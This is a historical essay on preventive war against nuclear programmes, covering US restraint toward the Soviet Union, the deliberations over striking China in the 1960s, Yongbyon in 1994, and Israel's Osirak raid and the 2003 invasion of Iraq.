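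Betts's first objection matters for the American case because many of the officers Gentile cites wanted permission to strike an enemy that was about to attack. The Eisenhower letter and the 1954 briefing are harder to dismiss on those grounds. They show that preventive war was a real option at the top of the government, although there is no sign that Truman or Eisenhower came close to choosing it.

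### Why both presidents refused

The shortage of bombs explains well why the United States did not attack in the first few years. Until 1949 it could not have carried out the attack that Harmon's committee evaluated, and that attack would not have won the war. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home. But if the shortage had been the main obstacle, the pressure for war should have become irresistible as the stockpile grew. In March 1954 Strategic Air Command told visiting officers that it could drop as many as 750 bombs and leave the Soviet Union in ruins within hours. Nine months later the government formally ruled out preventive war.

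By then the Soviet Union could retaliate. According to the December 1954 policy, the Soviets could devastate America's major allies and seriously damage the United States itself. So the period in which an attack might have been both effective and fairly safe was much shorter than the table suggests. The best years were probably 1951 to 1953, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had dozens, but for most of that time American forces were fighting in Korea.

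Even in those years, the Soviet army threatened Western Europe. Hermann, writing on the stability of crises, argues that this army, rather than Soviet atomic weapons, constrained the United States at first. Western intelligence overstated the danger by counting 175 Soviet divisions, many of which were well below full strength. The exaggerated estimate still affected the decision not to attack, as exaggerated estimates of German bombers had affected decisions in the 1930s. In Powell's terms, the expected war would have destroyed much of what the two sides were competing for.

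The threat to Europe also gave American allies a reason to object, and the United States needed their bases. Before the mid-1950s, most American bombers could not reach Soviet targets and return without them. A British government that expected the Soviet Union to bomb London was unlikely to help start the war.

The effect of moral objections is harder to measure. American planners were prepared to kill millions of Soviet civilians if the Soviet Union began a war, so the objection was to starting one. Memories of Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor made this objection especially strong. It evidently did not stop Eisenhower from raising the question of preventive war in 1953, but it made an attack much riskier politically.

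Nobody had a good answer to Eisenhower's question about what would come after victory. Bombing alone would only have delayed the Soviet programme, because a surviving government would have rebuilt it with a strong desire for revenge. To prevent that, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world. It would have faced this problem with fifty bombs or a thousand, which is probably the best explanation for why the decision did not change as the stockpile grew.

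Containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion and waiting for the Soviet system to change, was an alternative to preventive war. Nitze's group was not confident that the existing version would work, because it thought the trends were bad. But it believed a stronger version could work, and that was enough to make starting a war look worse than keeping a peace that might not last.

### What the lead bought

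The United States got surprisingly few concessions from its atomic monopoly. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused the plan, which would have required it to accept inspection and stop its own programme while the Americans still had theirs. The Americans would not disarm until they could verify Soviet compliance, so both governments faced a commitment problem. Meanwhile the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia.

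Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite the American atomic monopoly. In July Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although none could carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have helped, but so did the airlift's success, and Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after World War II.

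American superiority did not prevent the Korean War, which Stalin approved early in 1950, or China's entry into it. Eisenhower and Dulles later claimed that hints of atomic attack had produced the armistice of July 1953. But Stalin had died in March, and his successors wanted to end the war, so the threats may have made little difference.

Part of the explanation is that American leaders did not try very hard to coerce the Soviet Union. Nitze's group wrote that the United States was not prepared to force it into an agreement by threatening atomic attack. Such a threat would also have been hard to believe, because the United States had good reasons not to fight a war and Stalin could see many of them.

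The lead was probably more useful for deterrence. Nitze's group credited it with inhibiting Soviet aggression and giving the West time to rearm. The claim is plausible, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have attacked Western Europe. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that deterrence requires only a force that can survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return, and that further superiority adds nothing to security. That argument fits the years after 1954 better than the years of the American monopoly, when the Soviet Union had no bombs to retaliate with. Even during the monopoly, the American advantage did more to protect Western Europe than to change what the Soviet Union did in the East.

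## China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994: nuclear programmes left standing

A preventive strike on a rival's first nuclear plants looks much easier than defeating and occupying the Soviet Union, because the attacker only has to destroy a few sites. The United States considered such a strike on China between 1961 and 1964 and on North Korea in 1994, and the Soviet Union at least threatened one against China in 1969. None of these attacks took place. China had nuclear weapons by 1969 and North Korea has since built them, so we can compare what officials feared with what happened.

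### Kennedy's alarm

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first but began to withdraw its support in 1959 and never delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American records to trace the US response to China's nuclear programme. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China stopped.

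Nobody had yet given Kennedy a thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, from propaganda and trade to a blockade, sabotage, conventional bombing and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic, because China could sign under pressure and break the treaty later. He also worried about retaliation, and thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether force led to a wider war or to China quickly giving in.

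Kennedy tried to get that cooperation. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban, and told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said having the bomb would make China more restrained, since whoever lacked nuclear weapons "shouted the loudest". Politically, he also could not easily plot with the United States against another communist government.

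In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek, proposed sending Taiwanese commandos in American aircraft. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a suspected nuclear site in northern China, without being shot down. He had approved the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba two years earlier and did not want another operation based on hope. The CIA and Taiwan agreed to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested considering nuclear weapons too.

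Bundy later described all this as talk without serious planning. Burr and Richelson show that the planning was real, but they don't show that Kennedy would have ordered an attack. He died in November 1963, before anyone had finished a detailed study of the risks.

### The case against a strike

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, doubted that a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy thought. In October 1963 he argued that it would not change the real balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. He expected China to stay cautious and to value the bomb mainly as protection against attack, because the United States could devastate China without China being able to reach it. He worried more about the political effects, since China's neighbours might become more deferential to it and India might build its own bomb. He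 thought the United States could handle these problems by reassuring its allies and keeping enough conventional forces in the region.

In terms of bargaining theory, Johnson was arguing that the power shift would be too small to justify a war. The following April, in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Johnson (1964) estimated that a strike would put China's plants out of operation for "perhaps four to five years" at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. To stop China for longer, it would have to destroy laboratories that aerial photographs could not identify, and probably kill the scientists too.

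Johnson also doubted that the Americans had found every plant. If they missed one, China might test a bomb anyway, and the United States would have suffered the political damage for very little gain. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. It could also portray the attack as an attempt to keep non-white countries militarily inferior. Johnson preferred to reserve an attack for a war that China had started. He thought covert action would be easier to defend politically, but was unsure it would work.

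His doubts about the intelligence were even more justified than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear powers had, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They believed that a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, although it had produced weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have missed the source of the first bomb's fuel. Bombing Lanzhou as well might have stopped the programme early in the year, but by 19 August Chinese workers had assembled the test device at another site. A week later the CIA predicted that China would not test until after the end of 1964, but the test took place on 16 October.

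Some officials thought Johnson was too relaxed. George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought a successful strike would discourage other countries from building bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, called the likely consequences of a Chinese bomb over fifteen years "horrendous". He suggested that the first Soviet test might have encouraged Stalin to approve the Korean War. Walt Rostow, the head of the Policy Planning Council, answered that the Soviet Union had expanded less after getting the bomb than before.

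The most alarming forecast came from Rowen's part of the Pentagon nine days before the test. It assumed that China's nuclear forces would grow rapidly, and raised the possibility that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. Burr (2014) published the paper in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

### The decision of September 1964

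On 15 September 1964 Bundy met the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA. They agreed they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone, and President Johnson approved this the same day. They might still strike the plants if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason.

They also wanted to approach the Soviet Union again. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States. Burr and Richelson conclude that his response effectively settled the argument over a direct attack.

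Bundy recorded what the advisers preferred but not why. Burr and Richelson think the president mainly wanted to avoid a war with China, as he did later when he escalated the war in Vietnam. He was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. The election can't be the whole explanation, because he didn't attack after winning it, even though Chiang Kai-shek kept asking him to. Secretary of State Rusk had sent him a summary of Robert Johnson's conclusions in the spring before the election, but nobody knows how closely he read it.

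### The Soviet threat of 1969

The Soviet Union soon became much more worried about China. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the two armies fought there again on 15 March with larger forces. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush to deter the Soviet Union, which had been massing troops on the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression. They proposed talks, but also hinted that they might use nuclear weapons against China's nuclear sites.

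On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked William Stearman of the State Department how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed those sites. Stearman's record is in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, edited by Burr (2001). The Americans had asked the Soviets much the same question in 1963 and 1964.

American officials disagreed about what Davydov meant. The State Department called his question a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, observed that a limited war might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons for the United States. Academic consultants to the State Department, however, expected a Soviet attack to strengthen Mao at home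 and destabilise Asia and Europe, and they warned against giving China any reason to suspect American collusion.

The administration followed their advice on collusion, and a senior State Department official made the point in a public speech in September. Nixon was already trying to contact Beijing secretly, because he wanted better relations with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

Historians still don't know for certain whether the Soviet Union was planning an attack. Allen Whiting, a China scholar who briefed Kissinger that August, thought the Soviet build-up was large enough to suggest an early offensive. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate.

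What happened next fits Schumann's view better. China had ignored Soviet threats in March. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike, and a few weeks later China agreed to talks. It also dropped its demand that the Soviet Union first recognise the old border treaties as unequal. Gerson considers this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a state to do something. A government preparing a surprise attack would also have had good reason not to discuss it so widely, though it might have wanted to know how Washington would react. The Soviets may have been making real plans while hoping that threats would be enough. Burr leaves both possibilities open.

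The reasons for Soviet restraint are also uncertain, because the best evidence comes from American analysts rather than Soviet leaders. State Department specialists pointed out that a strike on nuclear sites could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. China had only a rudimentary nuclear force, so it relied on its huge population and the prospect of a long conventional war to deter an attack. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told a Pakistani visitor that such a war would "know no boundaries".

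The threats were dangerous even without an attack. Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover for a surprise nuclear strike. Mao and others left Beijing in October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. Talks opened that month and ended the immediate crisis, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that a final settlement took more than a decade.

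### Yongbyon in 1994

In 1994 the Americans knew where their main target was. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and a plant beside it for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The CIA believed that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. That May, North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six more bombs, and North Korea unloaded them in a way that kept international inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had extracted earlier. The United States asked for United Nations sanctions, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war.

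William Perry, the US secretary of defense, had ordered a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plants with conventional weapons. He and his advisers were confident the attack would succeed without spreading radioactive material. They were much more worried about the war that would probably follow, because North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many of them within range of Seoul.

According to *The Two Koreas*, by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, military leaders told President Clinton in May 1994 that the first three months of a war could leave 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers dead or wounded. General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, thought as many as a million people might die. These were estimates for a full-scale war, and North Korea might not have started one over a single raid, since it would probably have lost. But the United States could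 not count on that, and South Korea would have suffered most if Washington misjudged North Korea's response.

Powell's model helps explain why this mattered so much. North Korea could already make war ruinous with ordinary artillery, so it had a strong deterrent before it had a usable nuclear one. Some Americans still favoured a strike. In June, Brent Scowcroft, formerly the first President Bush's national security adviser, and his former colleague Arnold Kanter argued that the United States should destroy the plutonium plant unless North Korea allowed continuous inspection.

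On 16 June Clinton and his advisers were discussing whether to send more troops to South Korea when the former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang. He was visiting as a private citizen, and the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, had offered to freeze the programme and let inspectors stay while the two countries negotiated. Carter annoyed the White House by announcing the offer on television before officials there had agreed to anything. But they accepted it on the condition that North Korea not refuel the reactor or extract plutonium from the rods. North Korea agreed, so Clinton never had to make a final choice between a strike and a growing arsenal.

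### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze the reactor and the plutonium plant, stop building two larger reactors and store the fuel rods under inspection. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. North Korea would dismantle its old plants in stages as the new reactors were built.

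The 1994 Agreed Framework was a practical response to the commitment problem. Each side made its largest concessions only as the other carried out its part, and inspectors could see whether the Yongbyon plants were running. Fearon recommends this kind of checkable limit on a rival's strength.

But inspectors could only check the sites they knew about. In the late 1990s North Korea began secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, with help from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network. The Americans were also behind on their side of the agreement, and the first new reactor had no foundations until August 2002. That October George W. Bush's administration confronted North Korea about enrichment, and soon helped to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and extracted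 the plutonium from the stored rods.

North Korea first tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, with an explosion of less than a kiloton. It had tested five more by September 2017, the last many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In 2017 it also tested missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

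The agreement failed to prevent a North Korean bomb, but a strike might have failed too, at far greater risk. The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected a strike to delay China. North Korea also never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The agreement's main weakness was that North Korea kept the 8,000 rods, so it could resume plutonium production quickly once the deal collapsed. Johnson had asked what the United States would do with the years a strike might gain. The same question applied to the years gained by negotiation, which the two governments did not use to reach a lasting settlement.

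### What was feared and what happened

| Fear | China after 1964 | North Korea after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| It would use nuclear weapons | It has not | It has not |
| It would attack its neighbours more | It fought the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979 | It shelled a South Korean island in 2010 |
| Its neighbours would build bombs | India tested one in 1974, but Japan did not build any | South Korea and Japan have not |
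| It would help others build bombs | It helped Pakistan | It helped Syria build a reactor |
| It would be able to hit the American mainland | It could by the early 1980s | It tested missiles with the range in 2017 |

Kennedy's fears were the most exaggerated. China had fought the United States in Korea before it had a bomb, and it did not fight the United States again after getting one. Gerson finds that China's nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on its decision to launch the Zhenbao ambush, though the attack looks like the boldness that Rowen predicted. China's neighbours did not rush to align with it. Burr reports that there was "no panic" in East Asia after the test, except in Taiwan. The Pentagon's forecast of 100 million deaths was far too pessimistic for 1980, when China was only beginning to test missiles that could reach most of the United States.

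A strike would also have put at risk a future partnership with China, which few officials considered at the time. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and China became useful to the United States against the Soviet Union. The historian Gordon Chang told the Los Angeles Times that the effect of an American attack on relations between the two countries would have been almost unthinkable. In 1963, the State Department analyst Helmut Sonnenfeldt had come close to foreseeing the partnership when he suggested that a modest Chinese nuclear force might serve American interests if it could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States.

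The fear that nuclear weapons would spread was better founded. Burr wrote in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that, as far as he could determine, nobody in 1964 foresaw that China would supply nuclear technology to others. But Rowen did, according to the Los Angeles Times account of a meeting that September. China later helped Pakistan build its bomb, and Khan's network in Pakistan then helped North Korea. The Chinese test was also one of several causes of India's programme.

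Officials correctly predicted that North Korea would build nuclear weapons, but their predictions of nuclear war have so far been wrong. North Korea's conventional attacks have not clearly become worse. In 1987 its agents killed 115 people by bombing an airliner, and in 2010 an international inquiry blamed it for sinking a South Korean warship and killing 46 sailors. The larger change is that military action has become more dangerous for the United States. A strike on Yongbyon in 1994 risked a war in which North Korea shelled Seoul, while a strike today could lead to a nuclear attack on Seoul, Tokyo or an American city.

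Decades without a nuclear attack are reassuring, but they don't show that the risk was negligible. If the chance of China using a nuclear weapon had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of it using none from 1964 to 2026 would have been only about 4 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been slightly better than even. The record therefore counts strongly against the highest estimates of danger but not against a small, persistent risk.

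Some of the Pentagon's long-range worries also look more reasonable now than they did in 1980. Its 1964 paper predicted that China would try to become a world power by reducing American influence in Asia and the western Pacific, and China now has hundreds of warheads. But a strike would have delayed the first bomb by only four or five years and would have given China a much stronger reason to treat the United States as an enemy.

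## Iraq in 1981 and 2003: a raid on a reactor and an invasion

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad before it had ever run, the kind of attack the United States had decided against in China. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely to end a nuclear programme that Iraq had already abandoned. Both attacks had a preventive motive, but the bombing took less than two minutes, while American troops stayed in Iraq for more than eight years.

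### What the reactor could have produced

In late 1974 Iraq began asking France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq an Osiris-type research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter quotes this remark but argues that Osirak would have been a poor source of bomb material.

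Iraq could have tried to get that material in two ways. It could have taken the reactor's fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 per cent, pure enough for a weapon. France had delivered about 12 kilograms by 1981, roughly half of what international inspectors count as enough for one bomb. Or Iraq could have put ordinary uranium in or around the reactor's core, where neutrons would have turned some of it into plutonium. Estimates of how much plutonium this would yield varied widely.

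| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Five kilograms would have been enough only for an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build, so the real times would probably have been longer. The estimates also depend on how openly Iraq was willing to cheat. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, gives 1 kilogram a year if Iraq used only the empty positions in the core. Surrounding the core with uranium might have produced as much as 10 kilograms, but the CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could have done this without French engineers or international inspectors noticing.

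Reiter thinks almost any serious attempt by Iraq to make plutonium for a bomb would have been noticed. French technicians worked at the site every day. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have used far more fuel than normal research required, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

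These safeguards had weaknesses. After an Iranian air raid on the site in 1980, Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months by claiming that the building was unsafe. Its agreement to admit French technicians ran only until 1989. The safeguards would have made cheating slow and risky for Iraq in the 1980s, but they gave Israel no permanent guarantee.

### The argument in Israel

Israel spent years trying to stop the project by other means. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) lists about a dozen approaches to French officials, as well as appeals to Italy and the United States. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor's cores in a French port before they could leave for Iraq. In June 1980 an Egyptian scientist working for the Iraqi programme was murdered in a Paris hotel. The two attacks delayed the reactor but did not stop it. A history by the US National Security Archive, republished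 as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), attributes both to Israel.

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, had also been defence minister since Ezer Weizman resigned in 1980. That October he asked his cabinet to approve an attack in principle, and a majority agreed. The heads of military intelligence and of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, opposed it. Officials who doubted the need for a raid thought Iraq could not have enough material for a bomb before 1985. Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor party, warned Begin in a secret note that "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst".

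Begin had lost his parents in the Holocaust, and he compared Saddam to Hitler. Days after the raid he declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine (*Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Begin feared the destruction of his country, so he thought even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb justified an attack.

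Ford argues that domestic politics was Begin's main reason for ordering the raid. Begin trailed in the polls in May 1981, and his Likud party won the election three weeks after the attack. But the air force had begun planning in 1977, and the cabinet had approved the attack eight months before the vote. The election explains the raid's timing better than the decision to launch it. A failed raid would probably also have ended Begin's career.

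### A deadline before the danger

Begin's advisers expected the reactor to start up within months, long before Iraq could have had a bomb. Israel said that bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. If so, Israel's last chance for a raid that would kill few civilians would come years before the threat it feared. Germany's opportunity before 1914 was shrinking because Russia was growing stronger. Israel, by contrast, could still have hit the reactor in 1982, but it expected a raid then to kill many more people and do Israel much more political damage.

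Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected the claim that attacking the reactor once it was running would have contaminated Baghdad. If he was right, Israel had more time to act than its government said.

Begin also wanted to act before the election, because he expected Peres to rely on diplomacy if Labor won. Peres was a friend of François Mitterrand, the new president of France, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. Mitterrand's arrival was a good reason to wait, although his foreign minister had said that France would honour its existing contracts. A leader who does not trust his successor to act may see his own term as the last chance, even when his country could still act later.

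### The raid and the reaction

Israeli planners considered sending commandos, but that would have involved more than 200 people and a journey of about 1,000 kilometres each way, so they chose an air strike. Older F-4 aircraft with guided bombs would have let the pilots stay further from Iraqi guns, but cloud might have disrupted the guidance. The planners preferred newer F-16s with unguided 2,000-pound bombs because destroying the reactor mattered more to them than reducing the danger to the pilots. The crews practised for more than nine months, and most did not know the target.

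Eight Israeli F-16s and six escorting F-15s flew for about an hour and a half at 100 feet above the desert. The F-16s dropped sixteen bombs, and all but two landed within thirty feet of the reactor's centre. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and all the pilots returned.

The raid surprised President Reagan's administration. The American ambassador in Israel had warned Washington in 1980 that an attack was likely, but the warning apparently did not reach it. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), by Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz, describes how the American response softened. Reagan suspended deliveries of F-16s because American law allowed Israel to use them only in self-defence. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to punish Israel, but the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, proposed to condemn the raid harshly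 and "draw the line on punishment". Reagan followed Haig's advice, and deliveries resumed within months.

On 19 June the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack. It said that Iraq deserved compensation and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspection, but it imposed no sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, suspended technical aid to Israel that September. These penalties did Israel little harm. Fear of isolation, which had restrained Bismarck, gave Israel little reason to hold back, because its main ally, the United States, was unwilling to abandon it.

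### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Defenders of the raid argue that without it Iraq would have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and fought an American-led coalition the next year. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to fifteen years. Jeremy Tamsett, a more careful defender whom Reiter answers at length, argued that the raid forced Iraq to give up plutonium and try to enrich uranium, which turned out to be much harder.

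Some American officials doubted this from the start. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a State Department assessment, written ten weeks after the raid, that found the attack had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in getting a bomb.

Iraqi sources that later became available support that suspicion. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. She described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Saddam had imprisoned his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979, but brought him back in September 1981 to work on a bomb. The new programme had its own staff and plenty of money.

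Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. He takes these figures from Jafar and another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza. Hamza is a doubtful witness, because even a former inspector who had co-written an article with him concluded that he exaggerated. Hasan (2012), in *Iran Watch*, cites the journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 people. The exact totals are uncertain, but the programme clearly grew many times larger.

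The secret program was also well hidden. In June 1983, almost two years after it began, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Jafar's teams worked elsewhere. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash effort to build a bomb with the French fuel, which the raid had not destroyed.

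The claim that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb in 1991 holds only if Iraq would otherwise have had one by then. Plutonium from Osirak would not have been enough. In 1991, after a decade of work by a much larger staff than it had before the raid, Iraq had still not solved several problems of bomb design, and it would have faced most of them whether it used plutonium or enriched uranium. This is Reiter's strongest point, and it makes this popular claim hard to accept.

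The raid's defenders have a better argument if they don't claim to know when Iraq would have had a bomb. According to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief that Braut-Hegghammer also wrote, Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspections. The raid blocked that route. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enriching uranium was harder and slower, so she describes the raid's effects as mixed.

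The critics need to show that Saddam would not have started a secret programme anyway. He had spoken of an Arab bomb in 1975, and his war with Iran gave him a reason unrelated to Israel to want one. Reiter himself accepts that Osirak was part of an effort to acquire nuclear weapons. The timing of Jafar's release suggests that the raid prompted the secret programme, as does Saddam's remark to him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. But much of this evidence comes from scientists who had reason to present their earlier work as peaceful.

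The raid probably made Iraq's secret nuclear programme begin sooner and grow larger, but it is much less certain that Iraq would have gone without one if Israel had not attacked. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed, not the raid, ended the danger. They happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

Israel's second such raid had a better result. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, and Syria denied having had a reactor, so President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating without public humiliation. Syria is not known to have restarted the project before civil war broke out in 2011. The Belfer Center brief suggests that the two cases might differ because a country with little nuclear industry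 may find it too costly to start again. But Iraq's programme was also at an early stage in 1981, and Iraq had far more money.

### The case for invading Iraq

The belief that the Osirak raid had succeeded influenced the American debate before the 2003 war. Reiter notes that Vice President Dick Cheney, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Secretary of State Colin Powell publicly credited the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb in 1991.

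In August 2002 Cheney warned that a nuclear-armed Saddam could seek to dominate the Middle East and blackmail the United States. Fearon had described this kind of fear, in which a state expects to lose bargaining power rather than to be attacked. President George W. Bush added a second danger in a speech that October. He said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could give such weapons to terrorists. He argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, because the proof might be "a mushroom cloud". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans found this persuasive.

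In a joint estimate the same month, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. They thought it might need less than a year if it could get the material for a bomb abroad. Part of the evidence was Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case for a revived programme compelling.

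International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The inspectors asked for more time, but the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

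After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year searching the country. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to revive his weapons programmes once UN sanctions ended. The preventive motive therefore had some basis in his long-term intentions, but Iraq was not about to become a nuclear power in 2003.

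Baghdad fell in three weeks, but most of the deaths and spending came afterwards. The United States disbanded the Iraqi army and tried to build a new state while fighting an insurgency and then a civil war. Nearly 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died by the time the troops left in December 2011. Rumsfeld had relayed an estimate that the war would cost less than $50 billion, but Congress had approved about $800 billion by 2011. The war also removed Iran's main regional enemy, and one of the insurgent groups later became Islamic State.

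### How doubt about a hidden programme led to war

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises how Debs and Monteiro applied their model of secret arming to Iraq. The United States could not tell whether Iraq had a nuclear programme, so it had to act on a guess.

Iraq's history made it hard to believe that it had given up its weapons programmes. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much nuclear work Iraq had concealed from them in the 1980s, and in 2002 Cheney cited their failure to detect it as a reason not to trust reassuring estimates. If the Osirak raid drove the nuclear programme into hiding, as Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter argue, it also contributed to the mistake of 2003. Saddam made matters worse by staying vague about whether he still had weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to think he did.

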